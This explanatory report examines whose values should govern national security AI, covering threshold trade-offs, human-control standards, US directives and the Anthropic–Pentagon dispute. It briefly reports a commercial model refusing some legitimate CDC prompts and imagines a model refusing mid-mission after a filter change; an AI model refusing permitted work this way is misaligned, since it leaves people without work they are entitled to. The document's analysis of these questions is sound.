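# Whose values should shape AI used in national security, and how human control of it can be representative

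## How values enter national security AI, and what human control means

National security AI is artificial intelligence used by a state's armed forces, intelligence agencies and other security bodies. Most of the debate is about its use in intelligence analysis, surveillance, planning and target selection.

Recent examples of three of them come from an October 2026 review by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress. The GAO reviewed ten of the more than 300 AI projects under way at the Pentagon, the US Department of Defense. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), the ten include systems that process surveillance, improve tactical decisions and automatically identify targets on the battlefield. By March 2026 AI was already helping to generate targets in wars including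 those in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran, according to Brianna Rosen of Oxford University in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*. The public evidence for intelligence analysis is more indirect. The US Department of Homeland Security revised its AI directive in 2026, and MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that the directive covers AI used by the department's intelligence elements. Use will probably grow, because in June 2026 President Trump directed the US military and national security agencies to adopt AI faster, as Stephanie Weaver reported in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (2026).

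### Where somebody's values enter

In this debate, a value is a judgement about what matters and how much, such as how much privacy a gain in safety is worth. Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, discussed values in *Comments for the DIB Consultation on AI Policy Principles*, a submission to a Pentagon advisory board. He wrote that every technology reflects the society that makes it, but that with AI, people write the values into code, where others can in principle revise them.

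To illustrate where this happens, suppose a domestic security agency holds travel, phone and bank records on 100,000 people. It buys a tool that scores each person on how likely they are to be planning an attack, and investigators open a file on everyone whose score passes a cut-off.

Before anyone writes code, an official has to choose the task. "Planning an attack" is a narrower target than "extremism", and a loud but peaceful activist is much more likely to be flagged under the second. The official also decides whom to rank (all residents, recent arrivals, visitors to certain websites) and whether to rank people at all or follow up tips instead. Ethical guidance may only weakly constrain these choices. Four of the ten officials in the GAO review told the auditors that their projects' requirements did not align with the Pentagon's tenets for responsible AI, though the tenets are guidance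 rather than rules and some of the projects were at an early stage.

Values also enter through the training data. The tool learns from past cases, which reflect where the agency looked as well as where the threats were. Suppose two communities have the same number of plotters per head, but investigators have spent ten years watching only one of them. The files will contain more confirmed plotters from the watched community. The tool will treat membership of that community, or something associated with it such as a postcode, as a warning sign. Investigators who follow its scores will return to the same streets and generate more files of the same kind. Lazar describes this as algorithms inheriting the injustices in their data. He adds that any decision based on historical data has a built-in conservatism, even if the history was fair.

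People also had to label those cases. Ashton Carter, US defence secretary from 2015 to 2017, pointed out in *The Moral Dimension of AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) that for most data sets a human tagger first put each item in a category, such as dog or cat. The taggers for the ranking tool have to tell a threat from a joke, a song lyric or a burst of temper, and taggers from different backgrounds may well disagree. If the tool uses a language model to summarise each person's file, other raters will have compared the model's draft answers and marked the better ones, and the developer will have trained the model towards their preferences. Lazar notes that the people who design AI systems come from a very narrow section of society.

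The developer may also set rules through a usage policy, which lists what customers may not do with its AI. Anthropic's insistence on ruling out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons led to its dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026. Whether scoring 100,000 residents amounts to mass domestic surveillance is a matter of interpretation, and the contract determines who interprets the rule. Rosen reports that a Pentagon strategy memorandum of January 2026 required the department to put an "any lawful use" clause into all its contracts within 180 days. Such a clause lets the government use the AI for anything the law allows, even if the usage policy forbids it. The memorandum also contains an unusually plain value judgement, that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh the risks of "imperfect alignment".

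That leaves the law as the outer limit, but much of what looks like law is policy that an agency can change by itself. The Homeland Security directive is a real parallel to the invented case. It bars officials from relying solely on AI output for an arrest, a search, a seizure, a civil penalty or the denial of a benefit, but not for opening a file. It also requires human oversight wherever the output is a principal basis for a decision with serious effects on people. Since the 2026 revision, MeriTalk reports, the department's chief AI officer can waive any requirement in the directive, including the prohibitions, if the exception is consistent with law, regulation and government-wide policy and the officer documents the reasons.

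### The cut-off as a value judgement

Somebody also has to set the cut-off. Suppose that 100 of the 100,000 people are real threats, and that the tool offers two settings.

| | Lower cut-off | Higher cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Real threats found | 90 | 60 |
| Real threats missed | 10 | 40 |
| Innocent people flagged | 2,000 | 200 |
| Real threats as a share of everyone flagged | about 4% | about 23% |
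| People the tool classifies correctly | 98.0% | 99.8% |

The lower cut-off finds 30 more threats than the higher one but puts 1,800 more innocent people under investigation, or 60 for each extra threat. If *M* is the harm of missing one threat, *F* is the harm of flagging one innocent person, and harms simply add up, then the total harm is 10*M* + 2,000*F* at the lower cut-off and 40*M* + 200*F* at the higher one. The lower cut-off is better only if 30*M* is greater than 1,800*F*, meaning that missing a threat is more than 60 times as bad as flagging an innocent person. No amount of data about the 100,000 people can determine how much worse one harm is than the other.

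Choosing the more accurate setting is also a value judgement, because the accuracy figure in the last row counts both kinds of error as equally bad. That weighting is strange for an agency whose job is to stop attacks. A tool that never flagged anyone would be 99.9% accurate, which is higher than either setting. Carter points out that the consumer internet and advertising firms that led applied work on AI can tolerate both false alarms and misses, because the result is only that somebody ignores an advertisement or never sees it, whereas either error is much graver in national security.

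The size of *F* depends on what a flag leads to. A ratio of 60 to 1 may look easily acceptable if an analyst spends ten minutes with a file and closes it, but much less so if the bank freezes the person's account. It also matters who is wrongly flagged. Suppose a minority makes up 10,000 of the 100,000 people and receives half of the 2,000 mistaken flags. An innocent member of the minority then has about a one in ten chance of being flagged, compared with about one in ninety for other innocent people, even though the same cut-off applies to everyone. A better tool would offer better pairs of numbers, but somebody would still have to choose between them. In practice, staffing may determine the choice, so that an agency with staff for 300 investigations ends up near the higher cut-off without anyone having weighed the alternatives.

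### What human control means

The last person in the chain is the operator, here the investigator who gets the list and decides which doors to knock on. Operators bring their own values and are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. Lazar thinks the whole chain weakens responsibility in two ways. It spreads responsibility among the people who designed the system, assembled its data, set it running and had final authority over it. It also makes each of them less responsible, because none of them could fully foresee what the system would do, and foresight is part of what makes a person blameworthy.

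The usual remedy is human control, a phrase that covers several different arrangements. With a *human in the loop*, a person must approve an action before the system takes it. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (Anneken, Burkart, Jeschke and colleagues, 2025) recommends this arrangement. The paper, from the German sensor maker HENSOLDT and the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, works through three hypothetical scenarios, including submarine surveillance and the protection of a military camp, and concludes that the human should remain the "final and sole decision-maker". Because the scenarios are hypothetical, they do not show how operators behave in the field. Under *human supervision with a veto*, also known as a human on the loop, the system acts unless a person stops it. It therefore acts even when that person is busy or asleep,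 whereas a system with a human in the loop would wait for approval. Under this second arrangement, the ranking tool would open files automatically, and an investigator could close them.

US policy on weapons adopts neither as its general standard. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It sorts weapons by what the operator does:

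- An *autonomous* weapon, once somebody has activated it, can select and engage targets without further intervention.
- An *operator-supervised* autonomous weapon can do the same, but the operator can step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.
- A *semi-autonomous* weapon engages only the individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific group; a model of tank is not.

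The directive does not ban any of these. Most autonomous weapons need approval from two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before formal development, and from a similar group of three before they are fielded. The deputy secretary can waive this review in cases of urgent military need. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are some supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles by engaging objects rather than people, where an incoming salvo may leave no time to consult a person.

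Carter was deputy secretary when the Pentagon issued the original directive in 2012. He describes imagining himself in front of the cameras the morning after an airstrike had killed bystanders, telling reporters that it was tragic, but that "the machine did it". He thought people would rightly find that answer immoral. He also deliberately kept the phrase "man in the loop" out of the text because he considered it technically ignorant and "utterly infeasible". He reasoned that such machines are meant to work faster than people and often out of contact with them, and that homing missiles have long steered themselves to their targets using software that engineers wrote years earlier. The directive was meant to demand more practical forms of judgment, built into the weapon. Carter also recalls that when people asked him as secretary whether there would be autonomous lethal weapons, he told them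 no. The directive is more permissive than that answer, since it sets out how officials can approve them.

The Department of Defense still hasn't defined "appropriate". The sentence is essentially the same in *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) and the 2023 version, and CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, called the phrase a centrepiece of the US position in talks at the United Nations. The Arms Control Association complained that the revision again left the phrase unexplained, and Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision a missed opportunity to clear up an ambiguity. Flexible wording has some merit, because a gun that shoots down rockets has little in common with an airstrike on a town, but it lets the Pentagon both set the standard and judge whether it has met it.

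The directive is also narrow. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic notes that it binds only the Department of Defense, which leaves out the CIA, the police and border control. It does not apply to systems that are not weapons, so the ranking tool would fall outside it for both reasons. Software that proposes targets for an officer to approve can also be exempt from the senior review, either because it is part of a semi-autonomous weapon or because it is not a weapon. Rosen thinks neither law nor policy has properly dealt with the harm such tools can do to civilians.

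Campaigners and many governments prefer a stricter standard, *meaningful human control*, under which a person understands what the weapon does, can foresee its effects and can stop it. Exactly what the standard requires is disputed. In the version that Anneken and colleagues summarise, a person must mainly be able to intervene or switch the system off promptly, to a degree that varies with the situation. Requiring foresight goes further. Anews explains in *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) that somebody who activates an autonomous weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when and where. An off switch does little for a person who cannot tell when to use it. The coalition Stop Killer Robots wants a ban on weapons that humans cannot meaningfully control and on autonomous weapons that target people, but states have not agreed to one. In November 2026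 a UN weapons conference gave its expert group two more years to draft an instrument, but no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The meaning of "autonomous" is also unsettled, as Noah Tan argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026).

### Three meanings of "representative"

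All of these standards concern how much control a person has, but they leave open who that person should be and on whose behalf they act. Human control is representative when the people who exercise it have the right relationship to the society the system acts for. There are three candidates for that relationship.

The public may have *authorised* the people in control, as when an elected president appoints a defence secretary. They may be *answerable* to the public, which can demand reasons from them and remove them. Or they may *resemble* the public, as a panel of citizens chosen by lot does. Each of these can easily exist without the others. Nobody can vote out the panel. The investigator with the ranking tool holds authority through a chain of lawful appointments, but may work in secret and have little in common with the people on the list.

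The political theorist Hanna Pitkin supplied the usual vocabulary in *The Concept of Representation* (1967). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* describes her four kinds of representation. *Formalistic* representation consists of authorisation and accountability. It lets an observer check whether someone holds an office legitimately and whether constituents can punish them, but provides no standard for how well they do the job. *Descriptive* representation is resemblance, judged by how accurate the likeness is. *Substantive* representation is action in the interests of the represented, judged by whether the policies the representative advances serve those interests. *Symbolic* representation depends on whether people accept someone as standing for them. Pitkin saw that these can conflict, particularly descriptive representation and accountability.

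The distinction between descriptive and substantive representation matters for security agencies because an agency whose staff mirror the population exactly could still set the cut-off to suit itself, while an official from a narrow background could set it with great care for everyone. Substantive representation is hard to judge, though, because theorists disagree about whether a person's interests are what the person wants or what would be good for them. The public's interests also conflict over where to set the cut-off, since the public includes both the 2,000 innocent people under investigation and the people whom a missed attacker would kill.

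The debate over whose values should prevail includes six positions. Defenders of executive authority hold that the elected government should decide, within the law, because voters chose it and can remove it. Others would let developers set their own limits and refuse to supply AI for uses they consider dangerous or wrong. A third group wants legislatures to write the rules and independent overseers to enforce them, so that an official cannot waive them. Advocates of public participation would ask citizens directly, through surveys or panels that hear evidence and deliberate. Supporters of descriptive representation want the overseers to reflect the society they serve. Some argue that the people these systems target or watch should count too, including foreigners who cannot vote in the country that runs the systems.

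## The view that the elected government decides, within the law

On this view, elected leaders and the officials they appoint should decide what national security AI is for, which risks are acceptable and where to set a cut-off like the one in the surveillance example. Only the law should limit them. The view rests on civilian control of the military, the principle that the armed forces take orders from people voters chose and can remove.

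### The argument from civilian control

President Trump relied on this principle in his June 2026 directive on AI. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) attributes public trust in the military to "an unbroken chain of command and accountability" that begins with the democratic process and ends with the people who carry out the mission. The White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), describes the chain as running from the American people through their elected president to the warfighter. In Pitkin's terms, this is formalistic representation.

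Defenders of executive authority argue that somebody has to decide how much privacy to give up for a gain in safety, even though people disagree and no expert can settle the matter by calculation. Voters elect a president knowing that the office includes command of the armed forces. The president appoints a defence secretary with the Senate's consent, and the forces obey them both. Courts can block unlawful orders, and voters can elect somebody else if the president chooses badly. An AI company answers to its owners and customers, and an ethics board answers to whoever appointed it. Defenders of this view can accept that either may have better judgement than the government, because their claim is about who has the right to decide, and good judgement alone doesn't give anyone authority over an army.

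Another argument is operational. Commanders plan on the assumption that their people and equipment will carry out lawful orders. Suppose a headquarters uses a language model to turn sensor reports into a list of incoming threats, and halfway through an attack the model starts refusing because its developer has tightened a filter. The staff would have to do the work by hand with lives at stake, and an enemy who knew about the filter might provoke the refusal.

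Under NSPM-11, agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company or adversary can block, disable, degrade or materially alter an AI system US personnel depend on unless the government knows and approves. They must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies whose conduct is repeatedly inconsistent with the policy. An agency head can grant exceptions of up to a year each. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* contains separate essays on the directive by two former officials, Horowitz and Vinh Nguyen. Nguyen, who was the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, sees the ban on "kill switches" as a response to the government's dependence on technology that it did not design and cannot replicate.

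The operational argument is strong against surprises but weaker against limits that both sides know in advance. A commander who learns before buying a model that it will not select human targets can plan around that, as with a vehicle that cannot cross a river. The argument supports a rule that no supplier may switch the system off during a mission, but it cannot show that no supplier may set any limit without the claim about mandates. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has come close to making that claim. Klare (2026) reports in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* that Hegseth responded to Anthropic's proposed limits by saying that only the Pentagon could set the rules for its use of AI products. The dispute has since reached the federal courts.

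### The Defense Innovation Board's consultation

An elected government with the authority to decide can do so in different ways, and the US executive has set values for military AI in two very different ones. One was a consultation that began in July 2018, during Trump's first term, when the Pentagon asked the Defense Innovation Board to work on ethical principles for AI. The board was an advisory committee chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google.

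The supporting document for the Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles* describes a 12-month process with two public listening sessions, three sessions with AI specialists, two practical exercises with defence leaders and personnel, and dozens of interviews. An internal working group of representatives from about 25 defence organisations and from partner countries met 13 times. The board wrote that it looked for experts with varying levels of support for the Pentagon, including none.

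It also invited written comments from anyone, but most of the people who responded already worked on the subject. The Defense Innovation Board's *Public Comments* (2019) lists 17 contributors, nearly all of whom gave an affiliation with a technology firm, a defence contractor, a university or a specialist body. They included people from Raytheon, Booz Allen Hamilton and the International Committee of the Red Cross, as well as Lazar.

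They wanted different things. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, argued that smarter weapons could spare civilians without full autonomy, for instance by deciding when to *prevent* an attack, and that the Pentagon had no need to give up meaningful human control. The Arms Control Association asked for a rule, without exceptions, that human operators exercise practical control over AI-equipped weapons. It also wanted these weapons to disarm themselves or return to base if they lost contact with their operators, and the Pentagon never to let AI decide whether to launch a nuclear attack. Brian Michelson, writing from the private sector, warned instead that too much caution in research and testing would create strategic risk in the next war. Lydia Kostopoulos, of the firm LKcyber, suggested a confidence rating on intelligence products that algorithms generate,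 and a hotline for staff with ethical concerns. Monique Kuykendoll Quarterman objected to the apparent lack of Black and Hispanic members on the board.

In October 2019 the board proposed five principles:

- *Responsible*: people exercise appropriate levels of judgment and remain responsible for how the Pentagon develops and uses AI, and for the outcomes.
- *Equitable*: the Pentagon takes deliberate steps to avoid unintended bias that would inadvertently harm people.
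- *Traceable*: technical experts understand how the systems work, and can audit the methods, data and design.
- *Reliable*: each system has a well-defined use, and the Pentagon tests its safety and security for that use throughout its life.
- *Governable*: systems can detect and avoid unintended harm, and a person or an automatic mechanism can disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

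The Pentagon adopted the principles in 2020, but they did not fully meet any of the Arms Control Association's three requests about control. The board kept the phrase "appropriate levels" from the Pentagon's weapons directive, and wrote that humans cannot be in the loop all the time because of the scale of interactions, the time and the cost. On recalling weapons, it said the Pentagon might already use non-AI systems that nobody can turn off or call back after a certain point, so a stricter standard for AI could constrain the department. The five principles contain no rule on nuclear weapons, but the board did suggest safeguards against escalation, modelled on the circuit breakers that halt trading on stock exchanges.

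Insiders had a more visible influence. More than 20 generals, admirals and senior civil servants "cross-examined" a draft, and the board says their comments exposed operational difficulties and helped it refine the recommendations.

The board's explanation of responsibility also affects the argument from civilian control. It regarded AI systems as tools without legal or moral agency, so responsibility must rest with the people who design, buy and test a system, those who use it in combat, and those who hold wrongdoers to account afterwards. It borrowed a test from theories of consent, under which commanders are responsible for using a system if their choice is voluntary, intentional and informed. Making an informed choice is difficult because a commander must reasonably understand what the system will do, and that depends on training and engineering rather than on who is elected.

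The meaning of "equitable" became important later. The board avoided the word "fair" because the Pentagon's mantra is that fights should not be fair. It thought the principle might apply less to combat than to matters such as promotion, where software trained on biased records could treat service members unjustly. One of its examples was a 2016 ruling against Idaho, whose automated formula for allocating disability benefits used flawed data and contained statistical errors. The board also noted that not all bias is bad. The principle was thus fairly modest and concerned accidental harm to people.

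### Hegseth's January 2026 strategy

Hegseth instead used three coordinated memoranda, dated 9 January 2026, and a speech on 12 January, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's briefing for contractors. The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Pentagon, issued its AI strategy as a six-page order to senior leaders. The strategy covers computing power, data, hiring and seven flagship projects, and has one paragraph on what "responsible AI" means.

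In that paragraph Hegseth wrote that diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and "social ideology" have no place in the department. He said the department must not use models whose ideological "tuning" interferes with objectively truthful answers, and must use models free from usage policies that may limit lawful military applications. He gave the department's chief digital and AI office 90 days, until 9 April, to set benchmarks for model objectivity as a primary criterion for buying AI. He gave the under secretary for acquisition until 8 July to put the "any lawful use" clause into the department's AI contracts. He also told the AI office to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line.

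In the speech at SpaceX's headquarters in Texas, Hegseth said "Gone are the days of equitable AI", according to Lopez's official news story, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. He said responsible AI would now mean "objectively truthful AI capabilities", employed securely and within the laws that govern the department. The memorandum does not use the phrase "equitable AI".

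Under Defense One's (2026) interpretation of the contract clause, a use of AI would have to meet only the legal standard that applies to the use of force in general. So if the law allows an officer to order a strike based on a human analyst's report, the clause would also let the officer rely on an AI system's report, unless another rule forbids it.

Hegseth's new definition leaves out human judgment, traceability and the ability to switch a system off, but other policies still cover some of these requirements. Directive 3000.09 deals with judgment over the use of force, though Trump ordered an update to it in NSPM-11. NSPM-11 also requires systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and it defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. The technical principles of 2020 therefore have rough successors, but the principle on unintended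 bias has no obvious successor.

That may matter less than the rhetoric suggests. If a tool flags innocent people because its training records were skewed, it is inaccurate as well as inequitable, and an official who cares only about objective truth has reason to fix it. The two standards lead to different judgments when a tool predicts well on average but makes most of its errors about one group. The 2020 principle gave officials a reason to investigate such errors, while Hegseth's strategy contains no instruction to do so.

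### Executive Order 14319 and ideological neutrality

The demand for objectivity follows Executive Order 14319, which Trump signed in July 2025. The order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. *Truth-seeking* means that a model answers factual questions truthfully and acknowledges uncertainty. *Ideological neutrality* means that it does not manipulate its answers in favour of dogmas "such as DEI". The order cites a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American Founding Fathers when users asked for pictures of them.

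The neutrality principle bars developers from intentionally encoding partisan or ideological judgments unless the user prompts them or can readily see them. A vendor can comply by disclosing the model's system prompt (its standing instructions), specifications or evaluations, so to that extent the order restricts hidden judgments more than disclosed ones.

Vought (2025), the director of the White House budget office, issued the instructions for agencies in December in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. Agencies must ask vendors for at least an acceptable use policy, summary documents about the model, resources for users and a way to report biased output. They may ask for more, such as the results of tests with matched pairs of political prompts. Hickok (2026) criticised the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak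 scrutiny of existing contracts. The guidance lapses after two years unless the budget director decides otherwise. By May 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) had issued instructions for applying the two principles to its purchases.

Trump's order called for exceptions for national security systems where appropriate. Vought exempted all such systems, though he "encouraged" agencies to apply the principles to them as far as practicable. The requirements therefore do not bind the systems this debate is mostly about. The next month, Hegseth's memorandum filled much of that gap within the Pentagon by making objectivity a criterion for buying AI.

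### Whether the 2024 framework is still in force

Until June 2026, a Biden-era policy applied to AI in national security systems. President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 on 24 October 2024 (White House, *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, called it by far the most comprehensive statement yet of US policy on AI in national security. A companion framework prohibited some uses of AI, identified "high-impact" uses that needed extra scrutiny and set minimum practices for managing risk, according to the privacy organisation EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

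The framework is almost certainly no longer in force. NSPM-11, which Trump signed on 5 June 2026, "rescinds and replaces" Memorandum 25 "and associated guidance". It does not name the framework, but the framework was a companion document with rules for carrying out the memorandum, so it fits that description. Trump gave officials 90 days, until 3 September, to issue a new governance policy for national security systems and produce a classified annex.

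Commentators disagree about how much changed, partly because they are looking at different provisions. EPIC objects that NSPM-11 has no equivalent framework. It also criticises the directive's references to the privacy of "American citizens", since constitutional rights and privacy protections also cover some noncitizens. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official responsible for emerging capabilities, sees more continuity than change, and Klare thinks the administration has become more cautious. Horowitz emphasises human accountability and Klare testing, and NSPM-11 sets real requirements for both. EPIC is concerned with limits on what agencies may do to people, and Trump replaced specific prohibitions of that kind with a general instruction to respect the law and civil liberties.

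### Reversal without a vote

Values set only by executive policy are therefore unstable. A year-long consultation produced the five principles, but Hegseth declared in a speech that the days of "equitable AI" were over. One president created the 2024 rules by memorandum, and another removed them the same way about 19 months later. None of this needed a vote in Congress. The January strategy also set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board", which can waive any requirement not in a statute.

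Defenders of executive authority can reply that reversal after an election is how democracy is supposed to work. Biden signed his national security memorandum on AI 12 days before the November 2024 election, which his party lost. Trump had promised to rescind Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and the Institute for Law & AI pointed out before he took office that he could rescind the memorandum on his first day. It would be odd if one president could, by signature alone, bind a successor whom voters had chosen to change course. If voters dislike the new rules, they can elect someone who will change them again.

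This is a good answer to the claim that reversal is undemocratic in itself, but weaker evidence that the public wanted these particular values. Voters choose between whole programmes, so an election result does not show what they think about unintended bias in military software. The principle that Hegseth rejected came from Trump's first administration, so the change does not simply result from a change of party. Trump cannot stand for president again, so voters can punish only the candidate who succeeds him.

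### Who decides what is lawful

A more serious difficulty is that what counts as "within the law" depends heavily on who interprets the law. NSPM-11 defines the chain of command in terms of a "lawful objective", and the contract clause permits any lawful use. The executive's own lawyers usually interpret the law first, often in secret.

Lawyers for the agency that wants to score 100,000 residents might conclude that analysing records the agency already holds is not a search and therefore needs no warrant. If they classify that opinion, the residents will not hear of it, and people who do not know they have a score cannot challenge it in court. NSPM-11 forbids "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities", but this would not help the residents much, because unlawful surveillance is already forbidden and officials can grant the authorisation themselves.

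Nguyen thinks the dispute with Anthropic raised the question of whether the developer, the executive, the courts or Congress should set the limits, but did not answer it. He favors Congress, because he thinks the executive should not decide alone what counts as unlawful domestic surveillance. Horowitz approves of the directive's language on accountability but doubts that people will trust this White House to apply it. He argues that accountability through the chain of command works only if those in charge respect institutional checks, and he reports growing concern that parts of the administration might not feel bound by rules that Congress sets.

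The case for executive authority relies on courts and voters to correct mistakes, and they cannot correct a legal interpretation they have never seen. A defender could fairly answer that every government has to interpret the law before it acts, and that publishing each legal opinion would help people under surveillance avoid it. Even so, the case is much stronger for published rules such as Directive 3000.09, which critics have challenged in detail for years, than for a classified annex.

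### What "neutral" can mean for a system with a threshold

Hegseth's demand for objectivity and Trump's for neutrality make most sense where a question has a factual answer, such as whether a picture of a medieval pope is historically accurate. Truth-seeking can require the ranking tool's scores to be accurate, so that about 4 in 100 of the people it rates at 4% turn out to be real threats, but it cannot determine whether a 4% chance is a high enough cut-off for opening a file.

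One natural meaning of "neutral" is that the same cut-off applies to everyone. In the earlier example, this gave innocent members of a minority a one in ten chance of being flagged by mistake, compared with about one in ninety for other innocent people. "Neutral" could also mean that every innocent person runs the same risk. Of the 2,000 mistaken flags, about 200 would then fall on the minority and 1,800 on everyone else. The agency would probably need a higher cut-off for the minority to achieve this, which would treat people differently because of their group. If the group is racial, officials might well call that discrimination on the basis of race, which Executive Order 14319 includes in its definition of DEI. Someone who prefers equal risks could just as sincerely call the single cut-off biased.

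Correcting the training data raises the same problem. Suppose a developer adjusts the records because investigators spent ten years watching only one community. A statistician would call this removing a sampling error. But the order's definition of DEI also includes building the concept of "systemic racism" into a model, and an official could describe the adjustment as doing that.

Language models make such choices even when every sentence they write is true. A summary of a man's file might begin with his two phone calls to a convicted bomber's cousin, or with the fact that the cousin is his dentist. An analyst with ten minutes for the file may well treat the man differently depending on which comes first.

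The most workable meaning of neutral is probably the one in the order's exception, that the user can see the judgement. For a threshold, the developer would leave the cut-off open, and a named official would set it and record that the agency treats one missed threat as being as bad as, say, 60 mistaken flags. This suits the argument from civilian control well, because somebody in the chain of command makes the value judgement, and superiors, courts and perhaps voters can see it. However, the published texts of the order, the strategy and NSPM-11 do not require anyone to record such a ratio. The nearest thing to an instruction on thresholds is in Hegseth's strategy, where he told the department to approach risk trade-offs and "other subjective questions as if we were at war". That is itself a value judgement, since it gives more weight to missed threats and less to mistaken flags, even in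 peacetime.

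## The view that developers may set limits of their own

People who hold this view think an AI company should be free to decide what to sell and on what terms, even to an elected government, and that the public sometimes gains when a company refuses. The best-known case involves Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models. It refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon responded by trying to shut it out of defence work.

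### Why a developer might set limits

A developer has trained its model and watched it fail in testing, so it may know better than a customer what the model cannot do. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made this argument to the Pentagon in an email of 15 January 2026. He wrote that Anthropic based its limits on its knowledge of how its models behave, including their "edge cases, and failure modes", and that it was not second-guessing how the department runs its operations. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quotes the email in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Contractors in aerospace and cybersecurity also routinely impose safety standards, testing requirements and operating limits, as Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, points out in *Why Congress Should Step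 Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (2026).

A company may also decline to sell for reasons unrelated to reliability. Castro describes the military and its suppliers as two sides of a market, in which the military chooses what to buy and companies choose what to offer. For example, several robot makers have pledged not to weaponise their general-purpose robots, and a military that wants an armed robot can buy one elsewhere.

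Finally, a company can act faster than a legislature. If a new technology makes something harmful possible before lawmakers have dealt with it, a supplier's refusal may be the only restraint.

These reasons support different limits. If a model is barred from choosing targets because it is too unreliable, the limit should lapse once tests show that it is good enough, and the Pentagon can run its own tests. The case for a limit on surveillance grows stronger as the technology improves, because a more accurate model is more useful for watching a whole population. But knowing how a model fails gives a company no special authority on how much privacy people should have, so to justify this limit it has to rely on its freedom to refuse and on the claim that the law has a gap.

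### Anthropic's two limits

The limit on weapons covered "lethal autonomous warfare", in which weapons attack targets without human intervention. Anthropic said Claude was not yet reliable enough for this, given how grave a mistake could be. A weapon could fall under this limit even if senior officials had approved it under Directive 3000.09.

Anthropic's reasons for the limit on surveillance were partly technical too. It warned that Claude might end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended". But it also argued that AI changes what surveillance can do "in ways that existing law was not written to address".

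Personal data that agencies buy is an example. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of someone's location history from a phone company. Data brokers sell similar records collected from phone apps. In 2021, the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden that it did not think *Carpenter* required a warrant for data it bought.

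The cost of analysis long limited what an agency could do with such purchases. If an analyst needs one working day to combine a person's location history, spending and web browsing into a profile, profiling the 100,000 residents in the earlier example would take one analyst more than 400 years. If a language model can produce each profile for a dollar, the whole set costs $100,000. The residents then lose the protection that high costs gave them, even though the law is the same.

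A defender of executive authority could answer that Congress should close this gap, and that a company that forbids a lawful practice substitutes its own judgement for the legislature's. This is a serious objection, but legislators wrote much of the relevant law when profiling everyone was impractical, so their silence about AI is weak evidence that they approve of using it for this.

### Claude Gov and its refusals

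Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. By January 2026 the usage policy for this work was looser than the commercial one. It allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but always prohibited the two uses in dispute.

The limits on those uses were promises in a contract, and Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. The company could not read the department's prompts. A monitoring tool in Claude Gov gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the tool could not intervene. Anthropic also could not alter or shut down a model the department was already running. It would have had to train a replacement to change the model's behaviour, and the department and outside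 cloud providers would have tested the replacement before approving it.

A model can also refuse a request because of its training. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). This is understandable, because a request about a dangerous pathogen may look much the same whether it comes from a disease specialist or a terrorist. Anthropic and its partners worked with the agency to fix the problem, and Lin found no evidence in the record that the CDC thought the company had acted maliciously or negligently.

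Trained refusals are harder to plan for than contract terms, because nobody can list in advance every prompt a model will refuse. A government version of the model reduces the risk of an unexpected refusal but does not remove it.

### From a contract to two lawsuits

Relations between Anthropic and the Pentagon were good at first. The department gave the company a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The restrictions on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare were already in place.

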